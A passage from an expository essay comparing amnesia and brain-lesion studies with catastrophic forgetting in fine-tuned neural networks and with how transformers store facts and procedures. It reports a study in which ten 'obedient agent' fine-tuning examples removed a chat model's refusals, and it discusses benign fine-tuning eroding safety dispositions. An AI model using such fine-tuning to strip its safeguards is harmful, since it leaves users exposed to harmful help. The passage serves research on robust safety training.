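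Researchers often have to judge a patient's character from the impressions of people who know them. Suzanne Corkin, who studied H.M. for decades, described him as courteous and altruistic, with "high moral standards". When she asked him about Scoville, the surgeon whose operation had caused his amnesia, he replied, "What he learned about me helped others too, I'm glad about that." McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues (2018) quote these remarks as anecdotes in *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*.

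Accounts of H.M.'s good manners are weak evidence that his values survived. Corkin met him only after the operation, so she could not compare him with his younger self, and nobody thoroughly tested how he made decisions that involved his values. He could also have been polite to researchers out of lifelong habit, in which case we could infer little from his manners about what he would do if honesty put him at a disadvantage.

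Patient D.A. provides slightly better evidence, because others knew him before his illness. Encephalitis damaged his temporal lobes and part of his frontal lobes in 1993 and left him with severe amnesia. Davidson and colleagues report that he has kept a warm, gregarious personality and uses humour to make up for his poor memory. Their account is still only a description, with no measurements from before 1993.

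McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) took a more systematic approach in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*. They studied five men in whom an autoimmune illness had damaged both hippocampi, with no detectable loss of tissue elsewhere. Close relatives rated each man's behaviour before and after the illness on seven-point scales. The largest average change was a rise of 2.4 points in how easily the men became overwhelmed. They also became more dependent and socially withdrawn, and showed less initiative. Their irritability rose by only 0.2 points.

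Even damage limited to the hippocampus therefore seems to change how a person seems to others. But some of the changes may result from forgetting. McCormick and colleagues point out that a patient may show little initiative simply because he cannot remember what he meant to do. The relatives also had to judge the men's earlier behaviour from memory, and the illness and its effects on the family could easily have influenced what they remembered.

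### Likes and dislikes without reasons

Amnesic patients can acquire new attitudes to people without knowing why they have them. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described hiding a pin in his palm and shaking hands with an amnesic patient. The next day the patient refused to shake his hand, but did not remember the pin.

Boswell, the patient who retained rotor pursuit for two years, took part in a more careful version, which *Emotion-based learning* reviews. He met three people working with the researchers, one of whom treated him well, one badly and one neutrally. A week later the researchers showed him photographs of these people, each alongside a stranger, and asked whom he would like best. He remembered none of the three, yet almost 80% of the time he chose the person who had treated him well, and he hardly ever chose the one who had treated him badly.

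Moods can also outlast the memory of their cause. In their 2018 review, McCormick and colleagues describe a study in which amnesic patients watched happy or sad film clips. The patients continued to feel the emotion long after they had forgotten the clips.

Boswell's companions behaved consistently, which probably made the learning easier. Patients do worse when good and bad outcomes are mixed, as they are in the card game that S.L. played well. In one study of the game, nine of 11 amnesic patients performed no better than chance, and in another, none of five patients with hippocampal damage learned to prefer the better cards. In *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014) suggest that such patients react to the latest result and switch to another deck after a loss. A person can thus learn to like someone without remembering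 any particular meeting, but may need such memories to form a balanced view of someone who is sometimes kind and sometimes cruel.

### Good memory and poor conduct

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, can change people's conduct while leaving memory largely intact. Phineas Gage, who injured the front of his brain in 1848, recognised his mother and uncle two weeks later and could name several people who had visited him. H.M. was profoundly amnesic two weeks after his operation.

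Patients with this kind of damage tend to know how they ought to behave. In one study, they disclosed inappropriate personal details to strangers without embarrassment, but felt embarrassed when they later watched themselves on video. Some who play the card game learn which decks are bad but continue to choose from them. Cao and colleagues found a similar gap between recognition and conduct in fine-tuned assistants. In that respect, ventromedial damage is a closer human comparison than amnesia or Parkinson's disease, because these patients no longer act on standards they had already acquired.

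The age at which damage occurs seems to matter. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a 2013 review, reports that damage to this region and neighbouring regions before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that resists correction. A child with such damage may never properly learn the standards that an injured adult knows but fails to follow.

Ventromedial patients have some trouble with memory, so the contrast with amnesia is imperfect. They can describe a single moment from their past in as much detail as healthy people, but may struggle to recount a whole event. They also seem less sure of their own characters. In *Present and future self in memory* (2021), their average certainty when judging whether they had various traits was 2.64, compared with 3.05 for healthy people and 3.25 for people with damage elsewhere in the brain. These scores measure confidence, not accuracy, so they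 don't show that the patients were wrong about themselves. Still, the patients could remember their pasts better than K.C. or D.B. could, and this did not make them confident about what they were like.

### Moral dilemmas after hippocampal damage

McCormick and colleagues also gave their five patients and eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence 50 short scenarios, each ending in a question about what the reader would do. Eighteen had no moral content, such as one about whether a farm worker should steer a machine towards the larger crop of turnips. Eight described selfish and plainly terrible acts, such as leaving a badly injured man at the roadside to protect a car's leather seats.

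Thirteen scenarios were difficult, usually because the reader would have to kill one person to save several. In one, a submarine is running out of oxygen, and the captain can save the crew only by shooting an injured sailor who will die anyway. Agreeing to shoot him is utilitarian, meaning it aims at the best overall outcome, while refusing is deontological, meaning it follows a rule against harming anyone even when breaking the rule would save lives.

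The patients agreed to the utilitarian action in 33.8% of the difficult scenarios, and the healthy men in 65.0%. The groups did not differ significantly in the other scenarios, and the patients rejected all the plainly terrible acts. The patients' values differed from those of healthy men where considerations conflicted, but a test made up only of clear cases would not have revealed this.

In interviews after the test, the healthy men typically said that they first recoiled from the idea of killing, but then pictured the scene and thought about the lives they would save. Most of the patients relied on gut feeling and did not picture the scenarios in any special detail. Hippocampal damage makes it hard to imagine scenes, so McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients could not picture the benefits vividly enough to overcome their first reaction. On this account, the patients kept an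 aversion to harm but lacked a way to weigh it against the lives they would save.

The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal. It was higher in the patients than in the healthy men in every kind of scenario, including the non-moral ones about turnips. The patients may have found the whole session stressful, so the measurement is poor evidence that emotion about the moral conflict in particular dominated their choices.

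A 2016 study by Carl Craver and colleagues is another reason for caution, because it found no deontological bias in amnesic patients whose damage extended beyond the hippocampus. Craver's team asked patients what was morally acceptable, whereas McCormick's team asked them what they would do. McCormick and colleagues argue that asking people what they would do provokes more emotion. If so, hippocampal damage may have less effect on people's judgement of what is right than on what they think they could bring themselves to do.

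McCormick and colleagues also compared their patients with six people from an earlier study who had ventromedial damage and had approved the utilitarian action in 70.5% of the difficult cases. The two patient groups clearly differed, but 70.5% is not far above the 65.0% for the healthy men in the newer study. The claim that the two injuries have opposite effects on moral choice therefore depends on the earlier study, in which the ventromedial patients approved such actions more often than that study's own healthy volunteers. The claim is also based on 11 patients in total.

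### Applying values to people and plans

Ventromedial and hippocampal damage also affect how people revise their opinions of others. In an experiment that Rubin and colleagues review, patients rated the character of unfamiliar people, saw each person do something good, bad or morally neutral, and rated them again. After seeing good or bad acts, the ventromedial patients changed their ratings the least, while the hippocampal patients changed theirs the most and tended to end up judging a person either very good or very bad.

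Rubin and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus normally supplies context from other experiences, and that without it people give too much weight to what they have just seen. J.C., whose predictions depended heavily on the last trial or two, may have had a similar problem. In the character experiment, the missing context might have been a sense of how people in general behave, including how often a decent person does something mean. It could hardly have been memories of the people being judged, because they were strangers. The hippocampal patients still treated good acts as good and bad acts as bad, but they gave too much weight to a single act.

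Choices about money show a related effect. McCormick and colleagues report in their review that, when choosing between sums such as £5 now and £15 in a week, patients with ventromedial damage are unusually drawn to the smaller, immediate sum, whereas patients with hippocampal damage are generally as patient as healthy people. Healthy people become more willing to wait if they first imagine a future event, such as spending $42 at a theatre in two months, but patients with hippocampal damage do not.

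Empathy may depend on memory in the same way, although the evidence is mixed. Rubin and colleagues reported that amnesic patients scored far below healthy people on a questionnaire about taking other people's perspectives. When researchers tried to arouse their empathy, the patients did not report stronger feelings or become more helpful. But K.C. had no difficulty inferring what other people thought and felt. The ability to understand another person's feelings may therefore survive when the impulse to respond to them weakens, but one patient with widespread brain damage is not enough to establish that.

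The cases indicate that people can have a settled character and firm moral standards without remembering the experiences that formed them, so values are more than a collection of remembered episodes. People may still rely on memory, or on the ability to imagine that usually goes with it, when they apply those values to difficult moral choices. The evidence for this dependence comes from very small groups, and nobody had tested the patients on the same dilemmas before they fell ill, so some of McCormick's five men may always have refused to sacrifice one person for many.

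Researchers who study language models can avoid that last problem by giving a model the same dilemmas before and after fine-tuning. If the human pattern also held for models, the model would give the same answers as before in clear cases but different answers where two of its values conflict.

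## How further training makes a network forget

Amnesia usually begins with an injury, but fine-tuning leaves every part of a network in place. It adjusts the network's weights to improve performance on new examples. Those weights also produce its responses to everything else, so those responses can change unintentionally. Researchers use the term "catastrophic forgetting" for a large loss of earlier learning during new training.

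Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the problem in 1989. Both also studied amnesia. Cohen had tested mirror reading with Larry Squire, and McCloskey later worked with Lonni Sue Johnson. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts one of McCloskey and Cohen's experiments. They trained a small network on 17 sums that involved adding one. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it on 17 sums that involved adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. It was 1% after ten rounds and zero by the fifteenth.

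People also forget when they learn something similar, which psychologists call retroactive interference, but they forget more slowly than networks do. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood taught people to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then taught them a new adjective for each syllable. People forgot the first pairs gradually as they learned the second. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a task closer to this one, it again forgot almost at once.

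### Interference through shared weights

A network with a single unit can show how further training causes forgetting. The unit multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are (1, 0). In task A the inputs are (1, 0), and the unit gives the right answer, 1. In task B the inputs are (0.6, 0.8) and the right answer is 0, but the unit gives 0.6.

Suppose an engineer now trains the unit on task B alone. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input, so the weights move along the direction (0.6, 0.8). They stop at (0.64, −0.48), where the answer to B is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. The answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.64, although the training included no example of A.

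The unit could have solved both tasks with weights of (1, −0.75), which give 1 for A and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for B. But many pairs of weights solve B, and gradient descent went to the pair nearest the starting point, which is 0.6 away, whereas (1, −0.75) is 0.75 away. Alternating between the tasks would have led the unit to the weights that solve both. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) makes the same point about larger networks, which do not forget when training interleaves the tasks, because the weights are then optimised for all of them together.

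The size of the loss depends on how much the two inputs overlap. Their dot product measures this overlap by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, which gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The answer to A fell by the overlap times the original error on B, or 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If B's input had been (0, 1), the overlap would have been zero and the answer to A would not have changed.

A similar rule holds for networks of any size. Training changes a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The gradient of a loss is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest. Let u be the gradient of the old task's loss, v the gradient of the new task's loss and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. One step on the new task changes the weights by −ηv and, to a first approximation, changes the old loss by −η(u·v). The step therefore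 improves performance on the old task if the two gradients point in similar directions and harms it if they point in opposing directions.

When a network has learned the old task well, u is close to zero, and so is this first-order term. That leaves the curvature term, ½η²vᵀHv, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss. This term measures how steeply the old loss rises on either side of its minimum in the direction of the step. It has the same form as the expression Shiromani used to measure how far an update changes a model's output. It also helps explain why a small update can do a lot of damage, because a short step in a steep direction can raise the old loss more than a long step in a flat one.

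Both terms appear in the example if the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1. The unit starts with no error on A, so u is zero. The first step lowers the first weight by 0.036, and the curvature term alone raises the old loss, by about 0.0006. The unit now has a small error on A, and the gradients of the two tasks oppose each other. In the second step, the first-order term adds about 0.0012 to the old loss and the curvature term adds about 0.0005. The second weight has no effect on A, so it is a flat direction. Changing only this weight would have taken the unit to (1, −0.75) without any forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation, the method introduced in the 2016 paper, applies this idea by slowing changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

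French suggests that networks may have "weight cliffs", places where even a small change in the weights would wreck earlier learning. His evidence is indirect, since it comes from a study of how long a tiny network takes to learn from different starting weights. But McCloskey and Cohen's results with addition problems suggest that the loss can be steep.

Many early remedies tried to reduce the overlap, for instance by letting only a few units respond to each item. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, apply this idea to LoRA. They divide the adapter into 32 parts and write each fact about a user to just two of them. Facts interfere more with each other the more parts they share, and not at all if they share none.

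This works for separate facts, such as a user's job, but a disposition would be harder to protect this way. French reports that networks with less overlap tend to generalise worse. Refusal is useful only if it extends to harmful requests that never appeared in safety training, so the network has to treat many different requests alike. Overlap lets ten thousand examples of refusal cover a new request, but it may also let a few hundred unrelated examples disturb refusal as a whole.

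### Erased or inaccessible

If a network stops giving an old answer, it may have lost the information, or it may still hold the information but fail to use it. *Retentive or Forgetful?* (Cao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gave an early hint of the second possibility. The researchers taught language models 23 types of fact, such as people's native languages and the makers of products, one type after another in repeated cycles. Models that started from random weights forgot each type as soon as they learned the next, however often the cycle repeated. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but gradually learned to retain every type. During the early cycles, their recall of one type would sometimes vanish and then quickly return when they learned another, unrelated type. Since the unrelated facts could not have supplied the missing answers, the models must have kept at least some of them.

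Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested the idea more directly. They trained a new model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, including each person's birthday, university and employer. They then taught it to answer questions about people from those biographies, using facts it had already learned. Finally, they trained it on questions about 20,000 people who were new to it. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10%.

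To find out what the model still held, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it from different points in training, retrained each one briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The facts were arbitrary, so relearning one person's birthday could not reveal anyone else's. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Recovered accuracy stayed near 100% through the first 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of training, so only the last four points look like a loss of the facts themselves. They use the term spurious forgetting for a loss of performance in which the earlier learning is still present and can return.

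During those first 150 steps, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions. The weight changes also fell in nearly the same space as the changes that had taught the model to answer the old questions. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps undid the model's way of answering but left its knowledge intact. When they kept the lowest layers of the network fixed, final accuracy on the old questions was 44% instead of 11%. Changes to the lowest layers seem to contribute to the forgetting, but 44% is far below the 96% that retraining recovered.

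The same team found a similar pattern in safety training. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with a perfect safety score on a set of harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent reduced the score to 0%. Training it on refusals of ten harmful requests then raised the score to about 99%.

The recovery doesn't show that the disposition was there all along. Ten examples seem few beside a whole course of safety training, but they may have been enough to teach the model to refuse again, because a single refusal is a good guide to how to answer the next harmful request. The biography experiment avoided this problem, since one person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. To show that the earlier safety training explains the recovery, the researchers would have needed a comparison model like the one in the hotel example.

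### Collapse, recovery and erosion

The old and new questions in the biography experiment had the same format, so it is puzzling that learning the new answers should undo the old ones. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) offer a detailed explanation in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*. They trained small networks on facts about two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For every attribute, such as home town or employer, they split the possible answers into two lists, one for each group. They then fine-tuned the networks on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's lists.

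Recall of group A went through three phases. In the more conventional of two network designs, it collapsed to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% even though the fine-tuning data contained no facts about group A, and then slowly fell to 75%. When the new people's answers came from both lists, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

In the simpler design, recall of group A fell much further, to 12%. But the network had kept most of the information that distinguished one old fact from another, since for 86% of the facts it still ranked the right answer first among the answers on group A's list. When prompted for a person's home town, it typically gave a city from group B's list but still ranked the right city above all the others on group A's.

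Palit and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much smaller model that they could analyse mathematically. Each fact has a key, which represents the question, and an answer. The key is

kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ,

where μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. A matrix W turns the key into an internal state, h = Wk. The model rescales this state to a fixed length and then converts it into a probability for each answer.

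Training on new facts changes W, and this moves the states of old facts as well. The state of an old fact with key k moves at the rate

dh/dt = −(1/n) Σⱼ (kⱼ·k) δⱼ,

where n is the number of new facts, kⱼ is the key of new fact j, and δⱼ is the gradient of that fact's loss with respect to its state. The term kⱼ·k is the same kind of overlap as in the single unit. The specific parts of different keys are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is close to α for every pair. All the old states therefore move together, at a rate of about −α times the average of the δⱼ.

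The average is large only if the new facts push in the same direction. At first they do, because the model spreads its guesses over both lists while every new answer is on group B's. Each new fact pushes all the states towards that list, including those of the old facts in group A. The model then favours group B's answers even for group A's facts, although the old states hardly move relative to one another. This shift is quick because the common push acts on every state with weight α, while the error specific to one new fact acts on that fact's state with a weight of only 1/n. Recall of the old facts can therefore collapse before the model has learned the new ones.

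The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales the state to a fixed length, so a larger common part shrinks the part specific to each fact. For example, if a common part appears at right angles to a specific part of equal length, rescaling cuts the specific part to about 71% of its former size. Early in training, this shrinking lowers the loss because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned those facts, their specific parts point to the right answers and shrinking them raises the loss, so training reduces the common part.

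According to the equation for its length, s, the shift grows when σγ₁ − sγ₂ is positive and shrinks when it is negative. σ is the size of the specific part, γ₁ is how far the common direction favours the right answers to the new questions, and γ₂ is how far the specific parts do. Moving every state towards group B's list helps the model find the right list but not the right answer on it, so γ₁ soon falls to about zero. After that, the shift grows while γ₂ is negative and shrinks once it is positive. When Palit and colleagues removed normalisation from the small model, the old facts never recovered.

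The slow erosion has a different cause. Each old state also drifts in its own way, because its key overlaps slightly more with some new keys than with others. These drifts accumulate, and training doesn't tend to reverse them. When the small model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer from the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer from a randomly chosen new fact. This is ordinary interference, in which one memory intrudes on a similar one.

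To test whether the common shift caused the collapse, the researchers removed it from the conventional network by subtracting the average change from the scores of the possible answers. Recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%, and only the slow erosion remained. The same explanation may apply to the sudden losses that Cao, Tang and colleagues saw in 2023. Facts of one type have similar answers, so learning them would push a model in one direction, and learning an unrelated type could then push it back.

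They also tried the idea on OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model from the Allen Institute for AI. They chose 422 facts that the model mostly knew, then fine-tuned it on facts about 250 invented people. Recall of the old facts fell from 87% to 28% by step 80. The researchers then calculated the total change in each of 112 weight matrices since the start of fine-tuning and removed the single strongest direction from each change. That direction typically held about 15% of the change's squared size. Removing it raised recall to 77%, while removing a random direction of the same size made no difference.

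The edit, which undid part of the training, did more than return the model to an earlier stage. It did reduce recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% at step 400. But in a second experiment, in which the new facts were the makers of real products, the researchers compared edited and unedited models when both recalled 34% of the new facts. The edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model 73%. The unedited model never recalled as many old and new facts together.

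With invented people, recall of the old facts partly recovered on its own after the collapse. In the second experiment, with real products, it never did, and by step 400 it was down to 55%. The edit raised it to 79%, so much of the loss was still a loss of access. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name hints at its maker, as a car model's name does, so the common shift remains useful and training does not reverse it. They acknowledge that the two sets of facts differed in other ways and that they studied only one pretrained model.

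Most customer data probably resemble the real products more than the invented people. A hotel's booking conversations share a tone and format, and in nearly all of them the assistant does what the guest asks. A shift towards that kind of response would stay useful throughout training. If the same shift made refusals less likely, the refusals might stay hidden and never return by themselves. Palit and colleagues tested only the recall of facts, so it is not known whether dispositions behave this way. Researchers could test this by removing the strongest direction from an assistant's fine-tuning and checking whether its refusals come back.

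### Savings as a test

In 1885, Hermann Ebbinghaus proposed a way to detect hidden memories. A person who can no longer recall a list of words may still relearn it faster than they learned it the first time, and the difference is called savings. If someone first needed 20 trials and later needs 12, they have saved 40%. H.M. showed savings on the shortened maze, which he relearned much faster after six days.

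In 1989 Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg found that a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly. Later studies found cases where this didn't happen, so catastrophic forgetting is sometimes as complete as it looks.

French reports that rats can also fail to show savings. The animals learned that pressing a lever would bring food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 seconds again. They adjusted to the second change no faster than to the first, as though they had forgotten the original delay. Other rats learned both delays during the same period and could later switch quickly between them. Savings may therefore depend on how the learner acquired the competing responses, as well as on how much later training it received.

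Faster relearning can have causes other than a hidden memory, such as familiarity with the words or practice with the type of question. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, controls for these using 576 invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", and a small Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. One version of the model learned the fact. Another saw the same name and answer equally often but never together. A third learned a wrong answer to the same question. Every version then received identical training on about 3,000 other facts before training on the original facts.

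The model relearned facts faster if it had learned them before. Zhou estimates that earlier learning saved about 0.7 of the roughly four updates needed to teach a completely new fact, or about 18%. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question probably does not explain the result. But the wrong answer may have interfered with the right one and cancelled out a small benefit from practice.

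The forgetting was also only partial. When relearning began, the model still favoured the right answer more strongly for facts it had once learned than for facts it hadn't, which might have made relearning easier. The savings remained after Zhou adjusted for this head start statistically. Zhou also tried to remove it by training the model harder on wrong answers, but this damaged the model too badly for the comparison to mean anything. Between steps 50 and 250 of the intervening training, visible forgetting deepened and then eased, while savings stayed about the same. Visible forgetting therefore poorly predicted how much easier relearning would be.

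A saving of 18% is small beside the near-complete recovery in the biography experiment, but the two tests measure different things. Zhou retrained the model on the same facts it was then tested on, whereas Zheng and colleagues retrained on some facts and recovered others, as expected if a common shift had hidden them all. Zheng's test is the better guide to dispositions. If engineers retrain an assistant to refuse requests about weapons and it also begins to refuse requests about fraud, something more general than the retrained answers has returned. The engineers would still need a comparison model to know whether the refusals about fraud came from the original safety training.

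### Lesion, interference or extinction

These experiments let us compare fine-tuning with three ways people and animals lose learned behaviour. A lesion destroys brain tissue, in interference new learning competes with old, and in extinction an animal stops responding to a signal that no longer predicts anything. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will stop if the bell rings repeatedly without food, but the response can return after a rest, in a different room or after a reminder. Extinction therefore seems to suppress the response without erasing it.

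A lesion is the weakest of these comparisons because the effect of fine-tuning depends on what the new data contain, and an injury has no subject matter. Palit and colleagues turned a slow decline into a sudden collapse by changing only which list the new answers came from. Refusal can be just as sensitive to content, as the Llama assistant's answers to the bank-robbery request showed. Unlike surgery, fine-tuning can also be reversed. Engineers can remove a LoRA adapter and get the original assistant back, and in OLMo 2 removing one direction from each update restored most of the lost facts.

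Interference describes the slow erosion well, because wrong answers tended to come from similar new facts. It also explains why the outcome depends on the overlap between old and new material. But the term usually refers to individual memories competing with one another, as the two adjectives for "dax" do, whereas the collapse affected a whole group of facts together and left their order almost unchanged.

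In that respect the collapse is more like extinction, because the old response disappears but can return. But extinction requires the animal to meet the signal repeatedly, whereas benign fine-tuning contains no harmful requests. The assistant loses its refusals as a side effect of learning something else, not because it has learned that it should now help with harmful requests. Extinguished responses can also return with time, but a network's weights do not change while it is idle. Its lost responses return only if someone trains it further, edits its weights or gives it a different kind of prompt.

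Forgetting is probably best described as interference with two parts, a loss of access that affects many responses together and is often reversible, and a slower loss of individual responses. The evidence for this division is good for facts but much thinner for dispositions. Llama's refusals recovered after ten examples, and probes could still detect harmful requests after refusals had weakened. Both results are consistent with a loss of access, but neither establishes that the original tendency to refuse was still there.

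Amnesia is an imperfect model for this kind of forgetting because it mainly prevents new learning, whereas a fine-tuned network learns new material easily, and that learning disrupts what it learned before. Even retrograde amnesia differs in this respect. W.J. recovered her memories, as a network can, but what she learned after her fall had not caused the loss.

In 1995 James McClelland and two colleagues proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences separately and slowly passes them to the rest of the brain, which protects older knowledge from interference. If they are right, H.M. lost the part of the brain that prevents catastrophic forgetting. He may have avoided such forgetting because he learned so few new facts that could interfere with the old ones. A standard language model has no separate store, so fine-tuning stores new material directly in the weights that produce its existing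 behaviour.

We therefore cannot use studies of amnesia to predict which old responses a particular set of training data will disturb, but they may help us predict which kind of memory the training will disturb more. Amnesia affects memory for facts and memory for procedures differently. If a network also handles the two differently, the same fine-tuning could interfere more with one than with the other.

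## Memory for facts and for procedures inside a transformer

Procedures outlast facts in people with amnesia, but Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did not find the same in networks. In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, they borrowed the distinction between declarative and procedural memory from studies of amnesia and Parkinson's disease, designed a task for each kind, and measured how much of one a network kept while it learned the other. The result depended heavily on which part of the network they trained.

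### Attention and feed-forward layers

Modern language models are transformers, networks that represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and update it over many layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, processes each token's vector separately. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of attention in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a prompt mentions Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because attention copies the name from its earlier mention.

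Finding and copying use separate weights, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed. The query and key projections, W_Q and W_K, give each earlier token j a score for the current token i:

score = (W_Q xᵢ)·(W_K xⱼ),

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the tokens' vectors. Tokens with high scores get most of the attention. The value and output projections, W_V and W_O, determine what the network copies from them, since each token contributes W_O W_V xⱼ in proportion to its share of attention. A bad change to the query-key weights can therefore direct attention to the wrong word, while a bad change to the value-output weights can garble what it copies from the right one.

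In its basic form, an MLP takes an input x and computes f(xKᵀ)V, where f is a simple non-linear function and K and V are weight matrices. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes that an MLP works like a large table of associations, in which each row of K responds to a pattern in the text and the matching row of V favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

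Recalling a fact seems to take both MLPs and attention. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how two older GPT models complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". MLPs in early layers add a range of information about the company to the vector at its name. Attention in later layers then picks out "Apple" and carries it to the end of the prompt. The two roles overlap, because the attention weights often contained links between subjects and their attributes as well.

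### Random sequences and graph searches

Ordinary text mixes facts with skills, so Peng and colleagues used artificial tasks. For declarative memory, a network had to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. No rule helps to predict the next token. A network that remembers nothing can only give every token a probability of 1/2,048, which amounts to 11 bits of uncertainty. The test skips the first token, so a whole sequence holds 63 × 11 = 693 bits. The amount that the network has memorised is

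693 + Σ log₂ p(xₜ | earlier tokens),

or zero if that sum is negative. If the network gives each correct token a probability of one half, for instance, 63 bits of uncertainty remain and it has memorised 630.

The procedural task was to search a graph, a set of 32 points with connections between some of them. The prompt listed the connections, and the network had to write out the ones a search algorithm would follow, in order. Breadth-first search checks all the neighbours of the starting point before moving further out, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. An answer could contain up to 31 steps, and every step had to be right for it to count as correct. All the test graphs were new to the network, so it could not succeed by remembering answers.

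Peng and colleagues first trained a network with 25 million weights on breadth-first search and 196,000 random sequences together. It solved 93% of the test graphs and stored about 3.6 bits per weight, roughly the most that such a network can hold. They then trained copies of it on either depth-first search or a new set of sequences, changing only one part of each copy, such as the query-key weights. The MLPs contain almost four times as many weights as either pair of attention projections, so in some copies they trained only a random portion of the MLP weights, about as many as in one pair.

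In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from copies that learned the new search, and the last two from copies that learned new sequences.

| Part trained | New searches correct | Old sequences kept | New bits stored per trained weight | Tokens correct in old searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-key | 91.2% | 54% | 1.54 | 22.8% |
| Value-output | 91.2% | 19% | 2.30 | almost 0% |
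| MLPs | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 | 49.0% |
| Portion of MLPs | about 86% | 39% | 2.70 | 59.5% |

Attention learned the new procedure best, and MLPs stored new facts best. Peng and colleagues call this a double dissociation, after the one found in humans, but theirs is weaker. Parkinson's patients failed to learn the weather task at all, while every part of the network could learn both tasks to some extent. The full MLPs trailed attention on the new search procedure by less than a point, and the gap reached about five points only when the two had equal numbers of trainable weights.

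The query-key and value-output weights learned the new search equally well, but training the query-key weights preserved 54% of the old facts, while training the value-output weights preserved only 19%. How well a part learns something new is therefore a poor guide to how much old learning the training destroys. A second run, which started with far fewer sequences than the network could hold, produced a similar pattern, so overcrowding alone does not explain the losses.

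### Why the old procedure scored zero

After learning new sequences, no copy could complete a single breadth-first search, whichever part had changed. But some of the skill remained. Given the correct answer up to a certain point, the copy with a partly trained MLP predicted the next token correctly 59.5% of the time.

Small errors add up over a long answer. If a network gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, it completes 31 steps only about 20% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to calculate the longest task that a model can complete with probability s, which is ln s / ln p steps. To complete 31 steps half the time, a network needs to be about 97.8% accurate on each. At 59.5%, its chance of completing all 31 would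 be about one in ten million.

The steps can depend on one another. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, the models made more errors if earlier turns contained errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for AI agents, therefore treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not an established law. A graph search probably departs from this baseline too, since one wrong step changes what the next step should be.

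The score of zero is also hard to compare with the result for facts, because the researchers measured facts in bits, which gives credit for partial memory, but gave no credit for a search with one mistake. The procedure looks much less fragile by token accuracy, although a percentage of tokens and a percentage of bits are still different scales. The experiment doesn't establish that procedures are more fragile than facts, but it counts against the prediction from amnesia, because a procedure that survived as well as H.M.'s mirror drawing would still have worked from start to finish.

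How much compounding affects a disposition depends on the task. An assistant can refuse a request for a weapon in its first sentence, so slightly weakening its disposition to refuse should cause only slightly more failures. An agent that has to act carefully at each of 31 steps is closer to the graph search, and if it is careful 95% of the time, it could still make a mistake in most of its tasks.

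### Losing access to a stored fact

Peng and colleagues suspected that value-output training did so much damage because it cut the network off from facts stored in the MLPs. To investigate, they replaced the weights of one part with random numbers, retrained the whole network and tracked which abilities came back. An ability should return quickly if that part had only supported it, because the core of the ability would have survived elsewhere.

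Retraining restored breadth-first search fastest after a reset of the MLPs. It took longer after a reset of the value-output weights, longer still after a reset of the query-key weights, and longest after a reset of all the attention weights. The skill therefore seems to be stored mainly in attention. This evidence is indirect, because the retraining used the full set of search examples and could have taught the skill again from scratch.

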